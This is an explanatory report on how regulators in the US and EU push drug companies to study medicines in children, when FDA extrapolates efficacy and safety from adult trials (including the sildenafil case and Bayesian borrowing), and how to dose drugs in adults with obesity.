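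The due-diligence test protects a company that tried hard to enrol children and could not find enough, but it also lets a slow company argue that it did its best. The test matters only after a company misses its current deadline, and FDA often extends deadlines. More than half of the studies that McGonigle and colleagues checked had extended deadlines, and a company that met its new deadline would not have to show due diligence. FDA also cannot send a letter until the deadline for the final report has passed, even if it has known for years that a trial was behind schedule. Refusing weak requests for extensions could therefore matter as much as the new fines.

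Even so, the fines could affect many companies. Pharma Now's *FDA's 195-entry PREA table signals tighter pediatric enforcement* (2026) reports that FDA's public table of non-compliance letters had 195 entries in May. But FDA may struggle to use its new power if courts apply reasoning similar to that in a tobacco case to drug companies. FDA Law Blog reports that a federal appeals court threw out the fine in that case because it found FDA's penalty unconstitutional. The government has since been looking for other ways for FDA to pursue civil penalties.

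Companies may also be able to avoid the requirement. PREA doesn't apply to generic drugs, so Karst suggests that a company could seek approval for a generic copy of its own product, give up the original approval and sell the copy under the familiar brand name. Karst knows of no such application that FDA has approved. The company would need new data, including a study showing that the body absorbs the copy in the same way as the original, but this would probably cost less than a long trial in children. FDA or Congress may therefore need to close this loophole if a company tries to use it.

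The 2026 Act also extends a voucher programme to September 2029, according to JD Supra's *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act*. A company that develops a treatment for a rare childhood disease can earn a voucher for faster FDA review of another, more profitable drug. The Act also lets FDA require studies of some combinations of cancer drugs in children.

### The new European rules

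The EU has adopted its own reform, which repeals the separate Paediatric Regulation and moves its requirements, including paediatric investigation plans, into the general law on medicines. The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026) reported in September that national governments had approved the reform. The European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November, and the EU published the new laws on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most provisions will not apply until December 2028.

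*A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the European Commission's health department, DG SANTE, outlines the changes. The most important is that a company with a drug for a disease only adults get may now have to study the drug in children if the way it works could help with a childhood disease in the same therapeutic area. The US has a similar rule, but only for cancer drugs.

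Companies will also be able to submit some plans in steps, which should help with the old problem of having to design studies in children before results from adults are available. The new law caps the length of deferrals, but regulators can extend them, so the cap's effect will depend on how readily they do. During a public health emergency, regulators can temporarily waive the requirement for a plan for relevant medicines. That could bring a treatment to adults sooner, but children might again receive it before anyone had studied its use in children.

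The reform also changes who reviews the plans. The Commission's chart of the new structure no longer includes EMA's specialist Paediatric Committee. EMA will agree the plans itself, and its main committee on human medicines will check compliance where appropriate. In *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), EPTRI, a paediatric research network that lobbied for several of the changes, welcomes the broader requirement and the more flexible plans but warns that EMA could lose its permanent paediatric expertise. This concern is plausible because deciding whether a study in newborns is necessary or feasible takes specialist knowledge.

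### Rewards compared with requirements

A reward works only when a company expects to profit from it, so rewards have done little for old drugs and drugs with small markets. A requirement can cover a new drug with modest sales, but the studies may cost more than those sales can support. Karst argues that the obligation remains however poorly a drug sells, and that PREA studies can make a profitable drug "effectively worthless", but gives no figures for how often this happens. If a company abandons a drug for this reason, adults go without it too, so the risk deserves more study.

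The reward also has a less visible cost. Patients and insurers pay brand-name prices for six more months, and most of those patients may be adults. This cost is hardest to justify when a company collects the reward for a study that PREA already required, which US law explicitly allows if the study also meets the terms of an FDA written request.

Many companies, though, don't finish the required work on time, while they take the reward's deadline seriously. Since 2007, a company has had to submit its results more than a year before its existing protection runs out, or risk losing the extra six months. For a drug with large sales, missing that date could cost far more than a published letter. But companies have little reason to finish much earlier, because they get the same six months whether they submit results three years after approval or ten. A reward that shrank with each year of delay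 would encourage them to finish sooner.

Neither approach works well if a trial is impossible or adds little. McGonigle and colleagues recommend setting priorities according to how much children need the treatment, how common the disease is and whether researchers can find enough patients. They also suggest considering when results from adults can replace a full trial in children, and when adolescents could join the adult trial. Companies plan for a study of blood concentrations to take about half as long as an efficacy trial, and such studies are more likely to be finished. Regulators could therefore get doses onto labels sooner by asking for efficacy trials only where they have reason to doubt that the drug will work in children as it does in adults.

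## When adult trial results can stand in for trials in children, 1994 to 2026

Since 1994, FDA has been able to approve a drug for children without a trial showing that it works in them. Burckart's *Pediatric Extrapolation in FDA Submissions* quotes the regulation, which allows trials in adults to supply the evidence if FDA concludes that the course of the disease and the effects of the drug are sufficiently similar in adults and children. Where needed, the company must add safety data from children and pharmacokinetic data to set the dose.

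If both assumptions hold, researchers only need to find the dose that gives a child the same exposure as an adult. Bacterial infections fit these assumptions well because antibiotics act on the bacteria, which are much the same in children and adults.

In 1998 FDA listed the evidence that could support these assumptions: a shared cause and natural history of the disease, similar metabolism of the drug, a similar relation between concentration and response, and experience with the drug or related drugs in the same or similar conditions. The relation between concentration and response is probably the hardest to establish, because it requires measuring response in children, which extrapolation is meant to reduce. Older drugs of the same class can sometimes supply the measurements.

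### Full, partial and no extrapolation

FDA staff came to sort their decisions into three categories. Under full extrapolation, the company did not have to show efficacy in children. Under partial extrapolation, it had to confirm efficacy, but with less evidence than FDA would want for a new drug. With no extrapolation, it generally had to run two full trials in children.

Dunne and colleagues reviewed 166 products that companies had studied in children between 1998 and 2008. FDA had used full extrapolation for 24 of them, partial extrapolation for 113 and none for 29. Burckart's summary shows what it asked for in each case:

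| Extrapolation | Evidence FDA asked for in children | Products | Gained a new or wider use in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Pharmacokinetics and safety | 10 | 9 |
| Full | Safety only | 14 | 6 |
| Partial | One controlled trial large enough to show efficacy | 67 | 35 |
| Partial | One less demanding efficacy trial | 20 | 15 |
| Partial | A study relating exposure to response, or similar | 26 | 19 |
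| None | Two full efficacy trials | 19 | 7 |
| None | Cancer drugs, tested in stages | 10 | 3 |

The partial category was very broad. For 67 of its 113 products, the company still had to run one full efficacy trial in children, and the adult data only removed the need for a second.

In *Exposure Matching for Extrapolation of Efficacy in Pediatric Drug Development*, Mulugeta, Barrett and colleagues (2016) note that 61% of the products with some extrapolation gained a new use or age range in children, compared with 34% of the others. This is poor evidence that FDA correctly judged the similarity between adults and children, because a company that has to measure only concentrations and side effects can't fail a test of efficacy. FDA is also more likely to refuse extrapolation when a disease behaves differently in children, and adult drugs are less likely to work in those cases.

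Partial extrapolation has since become less common. Nguyen and Burckart's *Change in Pediatric Extrapolation of Efficacy from Adults* reviewed 230 products from 2015 to 2020 and found that FDA had moved towards both full extrapolation and none. Movement in both directions fits their view that FDA had learned more about when extrapolation is justified, and does not look like a simple loosening of standards. It is hard to check how often FDA gets these decisions right, because when it extrapolates fully, nobody has to run the trial that could prove it wrong.

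### Why trials in children fail

In one set of paediatric trials completed by about 2015, 42% failed to establish that the drug was safe or effective, so the company could not label it for children. A failed trial may mean that the drug doesn't work in children, or that it works but the trial could not show it. *Pediatric Trial Design & Endpoint Considerations*, a presentation by Green, an FDA physician, lists the main contributors to failure as wrong doses, differences between adults and children, and design problems, such as the placebo response and the choice of endpoint (the outcome by which a trial judges the drug).

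Children's doses often reproduced adult exposure only loosely. Mulugeta and colleagues examined 86 trials of 31 products for which FDA had extrapolated efficacy and the dose was meant to match adult exposure. Only seven trials set limits in advance for what counted as a match. Average exposure in the children ranged from 0.36 to 3.6 times the adult value. At a third of the adult exposure, a trial could easily fail even if the drug would have worked at the right dose.

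Some of the mismatch was deliberate. Researchers tested two doses of the HIV drug tipranavir in children, and the lower dose produced exposure reasonably close to that in adults. FDA approved the higher dose because exposure was linked to benefit and many of the children had virus resistant to other drugs. For nelfinavir, another HIV drug, no dose tested in children under two reliably produced the exposure that worked in adults, and concentrations varied widely from child to child. FDA did not approve it for that age group.

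A large placebo response makes a drug's benefit harder to detect. Suppose patients of any age improve by 12 points on a drug, but on placebo adults improve by 4 and adolescents by 8. The drug's advantage is then 8 points in adults and 4 in adolescents, so a trial in adolescents needs about four times as many patients. *Role of Model-Informed Drug Development in Pediatric Drug Development* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes how modellers prepared for this problem with guanfacine, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Their analysis suggested that adolescents respond more to placebo than children under 12 do, and that heavier patients get noticeably less exposure from the same dose. The researchers therefore set doses by weight and let doctors adjust them, and the trial in adolescents succeeded.

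Endpoints are a problem because many adult tests don't suit children. A toddler can't do a six-minute walking test, for example. Green surveyed 234 trials that companies submitted between 2007 and mid-2016, and found that 55 (24%) failed. Of the 141 trials that used the adult endpoint, 19 (13%) failed, compared with 36 (39%) of the 93 that used a different one. When both the measure and its timing differed from those in the adult trial, 18 of 26 failed. Trials with subjective endpoints, such as symptom scores, also failed more often than those with objective ones (31% against 20%).

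These figures don't prove that a new endpoint makes a trial fail. Researchers change the endpoint when the children are very young or the disease takes a different form, and either of those differences could itself make the drug harder to test or less likely to work. Green's advice to choose endpoints more carefully is still sensible, as is her suggestion to enrol adults and children in one trial when they have the same disease.

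### Seven epilepsy drugs

FDA had unusually good evidence for extrapolating from adults to children in partial-onset seizures, which begin in one part of the brain. Bi and colleagues report that these seizures have similar biology in adults and in children aged four and older, and that several drugs had worked similarly in trials in both groups. FDA and the University of Maryland then compared drug concentrations with seizure frequency for seven drugs approved for both adults and children. For each drug, the relation between concentration and response was similar in the two groups, with no statistically significant difference in the modeled slopes.

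FDA concluded that it could fully extrapolate efficacy in these seizures from adults to children aged four and over. A company whose drug is approved for adults needs only pharmacokinetic and long-term safety data from children.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A difference can be real without being statistically significant, especially if the data are sparse. All seven drugs had also won approval for children, so the analysis left out any drug that had worked in adults but failed in children. Even so, similar results for seven drugs are much stronger evidence than a general belief that epilepsy is the same disease at every age. They are weaker evidence for a future drug that acts in a new way, which the policy would also cover.

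### Sildenafil

Sildenafil, best known as Viagra, also treats pulmonary arterial hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs that can lead to heart failure. The drug relaxes those arteries. In a 12-week trial in adults, it increased the distance patients could walk in six minutes by 45 to 50 metres compared with placebo, and 20 mg three times a day worked as well as higher doses.

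STARTS-1 tested sildenafil against placebo for 16 weeks in 234 children aged 1 to 17. Beghetti, Rudzinski and Zhang (2017), in *Efficacy and safety of oral sildenafil in children with Down syndrome*, explain that the researchers chose low, medium and high doses to reach peak blood concentrations of 47, 140 and 373 nanograms per millilitre. The amounts depended on the child's weight. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2023) for the drug lists them, along with the doses that FDA eventually approved. Children take each dose three times a day:

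| Weight | Low | Medium | High | Approved in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 20 kg | not used | 10 mg | 20 mg | 10 mg |
| 20 to 45 kg | 10 mg | 20 mg | 40 mg | 20 mg |
| Over 45 kg | 10 mg | 40 mg | 80 mg | 20 mg, up to 40 mg if needed |

The main endpoint was the most oxygen a child could use during exercise, which could be measured in only 115 of the children. It rose about 8% more on sildenafil than on placebo, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Compared with placebo, resistance to blood flow in the lungs fell by 2% on the low dose, 18% on the medium dose and 27% on the high dose. A doctor who saw only these 16 weeks might well have preferred the high dose. In May 2011, Pfizer (2011) announced that the European Commission had approved the drug for children.

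Most of the children (220) continued into an extension study in which everyone took sildenafil. Over several years, 5 of 55 children on the low dose died (9%), 10 of 74 on the medium dose (14%) and 22 of 100 on the high dose (22%). *STARTS-2* (2014), the report of the extension, estimates that the death rate on the high dose was about four times that on the low dose, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 10.7. Only one of the 37 deaths came in the first year of treatment, so even a trial three times as long as STARTS-1 would not have revealed the difference in death rates.

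In August 2012 FDA added a warning to the sildenafil label that it did not recommend the drug for children, particularly for long-term use. Some doctors took this as a ban and refused to prescribe it. FDA (2014) explained that the drug might still be acceptable for some children, for example when they had few other options and doctors monitored them closely.

FDA also ordered the company to test the danger in adults. In *Randomized, Multicenter Study to Assess the Effects of Different Doses of Sildenafil*, Hoeper, Ewert and colleagues randomly assigned 385 adults to 5, 20 or 80 mg three times a day. Of the patients on 5 mg, 26% died, compared with 20% on 20 mg and 15% on 80 mg. The estimated death rate on the highest dose was about half that on the lowest. The data were still consistent with no difference, but they ruled out the doubling of deaths that the trial was designed to detect, and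 the researchers stopped it early.

In January 2023 FDA approved sildenafil for children aged 1 to 17. FDA (2023) argued that the higher doses probably had not caused the children's deaths, given the results in adults and the expected similarity of the disease in adults and children. FDA therefore extrapolated safety from adults to children, even though the data from children pointed the other way.

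Chance alone is unlikely to explain the conflict. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated ratios of death rates for children and adults are about 3.5 standard errors apart. If both studies were unbiased and dose affected survival in the same way at every age, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a thousand. So either children respond differently from adults, or something distorted the results of the extension.

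Doses changed during the study, which may have distorted the results, and *STARTS-2* reports that several further analyses cast doubt on the link between dose and survival. The low-dose group contained no children under 20 kg, but that can't explain the pattern, because three-year survival among the heavier children was still 94%, 93% and 85% on the low, medium and high doses.

It is also debatable how similar pulmonary arterial hypertension is in children and adults. Frank and Ivy (2018), in *Diagnosis, Evaluation and Treatment of Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension in Children*, stress that the disease in children is closely linked to lung growth. In an early registry, untreated children with the idiopathic form, which has no known cause, survived for a median of 10 months, compared with 2.8 years for adults. About two-thirds of the children in STARTS-1 had the disease alongside a congenital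 heart defect, while 72% of the adults in the safety trial had the idiopathic form. But 28 of the 37 children who died had idiopathic or inherited disease, so the adult trial was a better match for them than for the rest.

FDA's decision is easier to defend because the approved dose in every weight group is no higher than the trial's medium dose. Deaths were about 1.9 times as frequent on the medium dose as on the low dose, with an interval from 0.65 to 5.65, which neither shows harm nor rules it out. FDA therefore did not have to rely on adult results to justify giving children the dose on which the most had died.

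STARTS-1 also suggests that "children" may be too broad a group. It included 48 children with Down syndrome. Beghetti and colleagues found that the high dose lowered lung resistance by 36% compared with placebo in the other children, but did not lower it in those with Down syndrome. Only 14 children with Down syndrome were included in the high-dose result, and some may have had undiagnosed airway obstruction, so this finding needs confirmation.

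### The 2024 guideline

In August 2024, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree common standards, adopted E11A, its guideline on paediatric extrapolation. FDA issued it as US guidance in December 2024, and it took effect in the EU in January 2025. EMA's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) drops the categories of full, partial and no extrapolation and treats similarity between adults and children as a matter of degree. Companies are expected to identify what is still unknown about the drug in children and which study is needed to find out.

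A company begins with an "extrapolation concept", a summary of what researchers know about the disease, the drug and the response to treatment, both in a reference population, usually adults, and in the children it wants to treat. The evidence can include trials of related drugs, animal studies, patient registries and models. The company has to judge how strong each piece is, and then it lists the remaining gaps.

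The "extrapolation plan" sets out how to fill those gaps. If only the dose is in doubt, the company can match adult exposure and check it with blood samples. If the response is also in doubt, it might measure a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, that tracks the drug's benefit in adults. If the doubts are larger, the company needs to run an efficacy trial, which may need a randomised control group. The company revises the concept as results come in. In rare cases, when the existing evidence is very good, it may not need new data from children.

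The guideline also addresses the loose matching that Mulugeta and colleagues found. Companies should now define the target exposure and the acceptable range before the study. EMA rejects a single range for every drug, because a small overdose matters much more for some drugs than for others. It also warns against comparing averages alone, because overdoses and underdoses can cancel out. Companies can instead estimate the share of children at each age and weight whose exposure would fall within the range.

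The biggest change from earlier practice is that E11A allows companies to use safety data from adults, or from children with other diseases, to decide how much more they need to collect. Burckart's slides give FDA's older position under the heading "Pediatric Safety is Not Extrapolated".

The FDA had already done something similar with adalimumab, which it approved for adolescents with hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, without a trial in them. Bi and colleagues explain that evidence of efficacy came from adults with the disease and the dose came from a model. Evidence of safety came from children who had taken the drug for psoriasis, Crohn's disease or arthritis. This case is fairly strong because the safety data came from young patients who differed only in their disease.

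Adult data are less useful for predicting harms such as the slower growth that corticosteroids can cause in children. EMA therefore advises companies to consider collecting more safety data when a drug has known age-related risks, belongs to a new class or has a narrow gap between useful and toxic doses. It may ask for some of these data after approval because effects on growth can take years to appear.

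The guideline largely agrees with Rose about adolescents. It strongly recommends including them in adult trials, or studying them in parallel, when the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in both groups.

### How much the adult results should count

When a company does run a trial in children, it can combine the results with those from adults. Statisticians call this borrowing and often do it with Bayesian methods. These start from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown effect, based here on the adult results. They then update it with data from the trial in children.

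Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 10 points in adults, with a standard error of 1. A small trial in children finds an improvement of 4 points, with a standard error of 4. On its own, the children's trial is compatible with anything from a harm of about 4 points to a benefit of about 12.

If we assume that the true effect is identical in both groups, we can pool the results, weighting each by one divided by its squared standard error:

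pooled effect = (10 ÷ 1² + 4 ÷ 4²) ÷ (1 ÷ 1² + 1 ÷ 4²) = 9.6

The standard error is about 1, so the drug now appears to work almost as well in children as in adults. But the children's data hardly affected this result. The pooled 95% interval would have included zero only if the children's trial had found a harm of about 128 points or more. Even if the drug did nothing in children, this analysis would show a significant benefit almost every time.

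Now suppose that the true effect in children differs from the effect in adults by an unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 4. The adult result is then a less precise prediction for children, with a variance of 1² + 4² = 17 instead of 1:

effect in children = (10 ÷ 17 + 4 ÷ 16) ÷ (1 ÷ 17 + 1 ÷ 16) = 6.9

The standard error is now 2.9. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumed spread between the populations. It also gives the probability that the effect is at least 5 points, which we can take as the smallest benefit worth having. The last column assumes that the trial enrolled 50 children and gives the prior's effective sample size, the number of extra children whose data would provide as much information as the adult results.

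| Assumed spread | Estimated effect in children | Standard error | Chance of at least 5 points | Effective sample size of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pooling) | 9.6 | 1.0 | over 99% | 800 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 97% | 160 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75% | 47 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 52% | 12 |
| No borrowing | 4.0 | 4.0 | 40% | 0 |

Every row uses the same data, so the assumption about similarity alone moves the drug from probably not worthwhile to almost certainly worthwhile. Full pooling has the same effect as adding 800 imaginary children to the 50 real ones. This is why EMA asks companies to report the effective sample size of a prior and compare it with the number of real patients.

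The children's trial can't show which row is right, because results at least 6 points apart would occur about 15% of the time even if the effects were identical. Experience with earlier drugs for the same disease would be a better basis for the spread, which is partly why the seven epilepsy drugs are useful. If earlier drugs' effects in adults and children had usually differed by a point or two, a spread of 4 would be too cautious.

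Companies can also use a robust prior, which allows for the possibility that the adult results are simply irrelevant. One kind is a mixture. Suppose we give an 80% chance that the effect in children equals the adult effect, and a 20% chance that it comes from a wide distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10. The analysis then shifts weight towards whichever part better predicted the children's results:

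| Result in children (standard error) | Full pooling | Spread of 4 | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (4) | 9.6 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| −4 (4) | 9.2 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| 4 (2) | 8.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 |

The mixture helps most when the children's results clearly conflict with the adults'. If the children get worse by 4 points, the weight on the adult results drops from 80% to about 3%, and the estimated effect is a harm of 3 points. Full pooling would still give a benefit of 9.2 points.

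The robust prior gives much less protection in the original example. A result of 4 is about equally likely under both parts of the mixture, so the weight on the adult results stays near 80% and the estimate is 8.4, more than double the true effect in children if that effect is 4. With four times as many children, the standard error halves to 2, the weight falls to 35% and the estimate falls to 5.6. A robust prior can therefore limit the error from a wrong assumption only as far as the trial in children is large enough to show that the assumption is wrong. Lowering the starting weight from 80% to 50% also reduces the estimate in the original example, to 6.5.

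EMA asks companies to choose the method for borrowing adult data before the trial, to test how it performs when children and adults differ, and always to report an analysis of the children alone. The sildenafil results show why the separate analysis is useful. Pooling the adult and child comparisons of the highest and lowest doses would give a death rate on the high dose about 0.84 times that on the low dose. A doctor who saw only that figure would not know that in children the death rate was four times as high on the high dose as on the low dose.

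## Choosing a dose in obesity, 1970s to 2026

Adults with obesity have mature organs and usually the same diseases as the adults in drug trials, so most of the uncertainty in treating them is about the dose. Dosing per kilogram raises the dose equally for every extra kilogram, but most of the extra weight is fat, which clears very little drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on investigation of pharmacokinetics in the obese population* (2023) puts lean tissue at only 20–40% of excess weight. Dosing per kilogram therefore often gives people with obesity too much. Giving everyone the same dose can leave them with too little, because they also have more lean tissue and more blood than other people of their height.

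### Total, ideal and lean weight

Since the 1970s, pharmacologists have looked for a better guide to the dose than total body weight, the figure on the scales. Ideal body weight depends only on height and sex. Devine published the usual formula in 1974, in an article on gentamicin. Converted to centimetres, it is:

women: ideal weight = 45.5 + 0.91 × (height − 152.4)

men: ideal weight = 50 + 0.91 × (height − 152.4)

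Lean body weight is an estimate of what a person would weigh without fat. Janmahasatian and colleagues published the formulas that most researchers now use in 2005:

women: lean weight = 9270 × total weight ÷ (8780 + 244 × BMI)

men: lean weight = 9270 × total weight ÷ (6680 + 216 × BMI)

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Doctors define obesity in adults as a BMI of 30 or more.

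Take a woman who is 1.65 m tall, first at 60 kg and then at 150 kg:

| Measure | At 60 kg | At 150 kg | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 60 kg | 150 kg | 2.5 times |
| Lean weight | 39 kg | 63 kg | 1.6 times |
| Ideal weight | 57 kg | 57 kg | none |
| Adjusted weight (ideal weight plus 40% of the rest) | 58 kg | 94 kg | 1.6 times |
| Body surface area | 1.66 m² | 2.62 m² | 1.6 times |

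Her fat increases more than fourfold, from 21 to 87 kg. If the right dose at 60 kg is 60 mg, then at 150 kg she would get 150 mg by total weight, about 60 mg by ideal weight and 96 mg by lean weight. Dosing by lean weight gives 96 mg only if the doctor first restates the dose as 1.5 mg per kilogram of lean weight. Multiplying her lean weight by the original 1 mg per kilogram would give 63 mg, hardly more than she needed at 60 kg.

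An older formula for lean weight, which James published in 1976, goes badly wrong in the heaviest patients. For women it is:

lean weight = 1.07 × total weight − 148 × (total weight ÷ height in cm)²

For a woman of 1.65 m, the lean weight given by James's formula peaks at about 53 kg when she weighs 98 kg, and then falls. At 150 kg the formula gives 38 kg, less than the 45 kg it gives at 60 kg. At 200 kg the result is below zero. In the dispute over which weight to use, part of the case for lean weight depends on this formula. Zhang, Krekels and colleagues (2022), in *Drug pharmacokinetics in the obese population*, point out that every study in one review favouring lean weight had used it.

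### First doses and later doses

A loading dose depends on the volume of distribution and a maintenance dose on clearance, and obesity can change the two by different amounts. Suppose that at 150 kg the woman's volume of distribution for a fat-soluble drug is 2.5 times what it was at 60 kg, while her clearance is 1.6 times as high. She then needs 2.5 times the loading dose but only 1.6 times the maintenance dose, so a doctor who bases both doses on the same weight will get at least one wrong.

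The drug's half-life in her body also becomes about 1.6 times as long. Without a loading dose, the drug takes longer to work, and it stays in her body longer after she stops taking it.

Apovian, Bruno and colleagues (2023), in *Incomplete Data and Potential Risks of Drugs in People with Obesity*, give examples of both problems. (Two of the five authors work for a drug-safety company.) The antipsychotic brexpiprazole has a longer half-life in people with obesity. Modeling suggests that they take much longer to reach an effective concentration, and that those who also have an inherited weakness in the main enzyme that clears the drug may never reach it on the recommended starting schedule. A doctor could easily conclude that the drug had failed. Apovian and colleagues propose giving each starting dose twice a day instead of once during the first week.

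The antidepressant vortioxetine has the opposite problem. Patients must wait 21 days after stopping it before taking certain older antidepressants, because the combination can be dangerous. Vortioxetine's half-life is about 50% longer in people with obesity, so Apovian and colleagues recommend that these patients wait 31 days. Changing the daily dose would not remove the need for a longer wait.

### Five common assumptions about obesity

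When nobody has studied a drug in people with obesity, pharmacologists often fall back on general assumptions about how obesity affects drugs. Zhang and colleagues tested five of these against studies that had measured the same drug in people with and without obesity. They found that each assumption was either wrong or true only for some drugs. The results for the first four were:

| Assumption | Result |
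|---|---|
| Lean weight is the best guide to clearance | Best for 5 of the 15 drugs whose clearance followed some measure of size; total weight was best for 9 |
| Volume of distribution rises for fat-soluble drugs but not for water-soluble ones | It rose for most water-soluble drugs, usually slightly, and varied widely for fat-soluble ones |
| The CYP3A liver enzymes clear drugs more slowly, and the UGT enzymes clear them faster | CYP3A: slower for 1 drug, unchanged for 5, faster for 1. UGT: faster for 6 of 8 drugs |
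| The kidneys clear drugs faster | Faster for 6 drugs, unchanged for 6, conflicting for 1 |

The success of total weight does not support a fixed dose per kilogram, because clearance rose more slowly than weight for eight of the nine drugs. Clearance of the antibiotic ertapenem rose with weight to the power 0.28, and clearance of the antifungal micafungin rose with weight to the power 0.74, close to the 0.75 that pharmacologists often use for children. For the woman who goes from 60 to 150 kg, these powers predict that ertapenem clearance will be 1.3 times as high and micafungin clearance about twice as high.

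These results also suggest that the choice between total and lean weight matters less than it first seems. In one study, vancomycin's clearance rose in proportion to total weight to the power 0.54. For this woman, that means clearance 1.6 times as high, which matches the increase in her lean weight. A study can distinguish the two measures only if its patients vary enough in height and sex. Several studies enrolled mostly or only women, so they were unlikely to detect an advantage of lean weight.

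Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the other exceptions to changes that offset each other, such as less active CYP3A enzymes in a larger liver with more blood flow. In one study, people with obesity cleared injected midazolam, which these enzymes break down, almost 50% faster than other people. The result reversed when people swallowed the drug, probably because more of each dose passed through the gut wall intact and reached the blood. A person with obesity might therefore need more midazolam than other people when it is injected, but less when it is swallowed.

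Some of the "unchanged" results in the review are weak. Average clearance of the sedative alprazolam was 4.0 litres an hour in 12 people with obesity and 5.3 in 12 people without. The difference was not statistically significant, so the drug counts as unchanged, but a gap of 25% could matter. In one model of the antibiotic tobramycin, kidney function predicted clearance and weight had no separate effect. But the estimate of kidney function depended on body weight, so obesity may still have mattered. The review is therefore stronger evidence against general rules than for the claim that obesity leaves any particular drug unaffected.

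The fifth assumption is that the dose for an adult with obesity also suits an adolescent with obesity. Zhang and colleagues found only five studies that tested this, covering three drugs. For busulfan, a cancer drug, age made no difference once weight was accounted for, but the heaviest patient in those studies weighed 109 kg.

For the other two drugs, clearance differed between adolescents and adults of the same weight, but in opposite directions. In one model of the anaesthetic propofol, a 15-year-old has 27% lower clearance than a 41-year-old of the same weight, although in another, age has no effect before 60. For midazolam, adolescents with obesity who weighed about 105 kg had 61% higher clearance than adults with severe obesity.

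One possible explanation is that obesity changes organs gradually. Blood flow to the liver may increase at first, while years of inflammation may later suppress the liver's enzymes. If so, a doctor would need to know how long a patient has had obesity, which formulas based on weight and height don't include. Adolescents also gain weight by growing. The midazolam researchers separated the weight expected for a child's age, sex and height from the excess, and estimated a separate effect on clearance for each.

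### Anaesthetics and heparins

Anaesthetists use propofol to put patients to sleep before surgery, and studies disagree about how to dose it in obesity. Three of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed recommended dosing by lean weight. Two found that clearance rose with total weight, but less than proportionally, and one found no need for adjustment. The measured effect of obesity on clearance ranged from none to a 2.4-fold increase.

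Part of the disagreement may come from treating the first injection and the later infusion as one problem. At ordinary weights, fat receives only about 5% of the blood the heart pumps and the internal organs receive 73%, according to the European Medicines Agency. A quick injection of propofol therefore reaches the brain long before much of it enters fat. Scaling that injection to the total weight of a 150 kg patient could produce a very high early concentration, which can lower blood pressure and stop breathing. During a long infusion, the concentration depends increasingly on clearance. So lean weight could be a good guide to the first injection even if total weight, raised to some power, is a better guide to the infusion.

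Heparins, which prevent and treat blood clots, show how much closely related drugs can differ. In one study, clearance of enoxaparin rose in proportion to lean weight, while its volume of distribution followed total weight. In another study, clearance of nadroparin followed total weight, while its volume of distribution followed lean weight. Clearance of dalteparin was 17% higher in ten people with obesity than in ten without, a difference that could be due to chance.

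The standard dose of enoxaparin for treating a clot is 1 mg per kilogram of total weight, twice a day. Many doctors fear that this will cause bleeding in heavy patients and cap each dose at 100 mg. An alternative is 1.5 mg per kilogram of lean weight. For two patients who both weigh 150 kg, the methods give these doses:

| Patient | Total weight | Cap | Lean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 1.65 m | 150 mg | 100 mg | 94 mg |
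| Man, 1.70 m | 150 mg | 100 mg | 117 mg |

The capped dose is nearly the same as the lean-weight dose for the woman but about 15% lower for the man, who has more lean tissue. Too low a dose could let a clot grow. The lean-weight doses are also uncertain, because the study that linked enoxaparin's clearance to lean weight included nobody with severe obesity and used James's formula. For patients as heavy as these, a blood test of the drug's anticlotting activity is a better guide than any of the three calculations.

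### Capping chemotherapy

Oncologists set most chemotherapy doses by body surface area. *Body surface area capping may not improve cytotoxic drugs tolerance* traces the practice to a 1916 formula that Du Bois and Du Bois tested on nine people, none heavier than 90 kg. Because chemotherapy is toxic, many oncologists distrust the large doses that such formulas give in obesity, so they calculate the dose for any patient above 2.0 m² as if that patient measured exactly 2.0 m².

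A woman of 1.65 m reaches the 2.0 m² limit at about 87 kg. At 150 kg, the cap cuts her dose by 24%. A man of 1.90 m reaches it at 76 kg, when his BMI is only 21. In *Influence of capping chemotherapy prescriptions on efficacy and tolerability*, Bouleftour, Raphard and colleagues (2025) cite their own earlier finding that doctors often capped doses for patients with a body surface area above 2.0 m² and a BMI below 25. Sometimes the same patient received capped and uncapped doses from different doctors.

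Dose reductions were common in the United States too. *Undertreatment of Obese Women Receiving Breast Cancer Chemotherapy* examined the records of 9,672 women treated between 1990 and 2001. Doctors gave a first dose below 90% of the standard to 9% of women of healthy weight, 20% of those with obesity and 37% of those with severe obesity. RAND's *Obese Women Receiving Breast Cancer Chemotherapy Are Often Undertreated* adds that severely obese women had fewer severe side effects than other women, whether or not their doctors had reduced the dose. Doctors may have given full doses only to the healthiest of these women, so this doesn't prove that full doses were safe for all of them. The study did not follow the women long enough to show whether lower doses led to more recurrences.

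Better evidence on safety came from CALGB 8541, a trial that dosed women with breast cancer by their actual weight. *Relationship between toxicity and obesity in women receiving adjuvant chemotherapy* (1996) analysed 1,435 of these women. *A Phenomic Perspective on Factors Influencing Breast Cancer Treatment* reports that the heavier women who received full doses did not have excess toxicity in the first cycle. But the trial counted a BMI of 27.3 as obese, so many of these women would not meet today's definition.

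In 2012 the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) recommended full doses based on actual weight, especially when the aim is to cure the patient. In *Appropriate chemotherapy dosing for obese adult patients with cancer*, Griggs, Mangu and colleagues (2012) reported that up to 40% of patients with obesity were receiving limited doses, and called the fear of overdosing them "unfounded". The panel found that full doses didn't suppress the bone marrow more in these patients than in others, and often suppressed it less.

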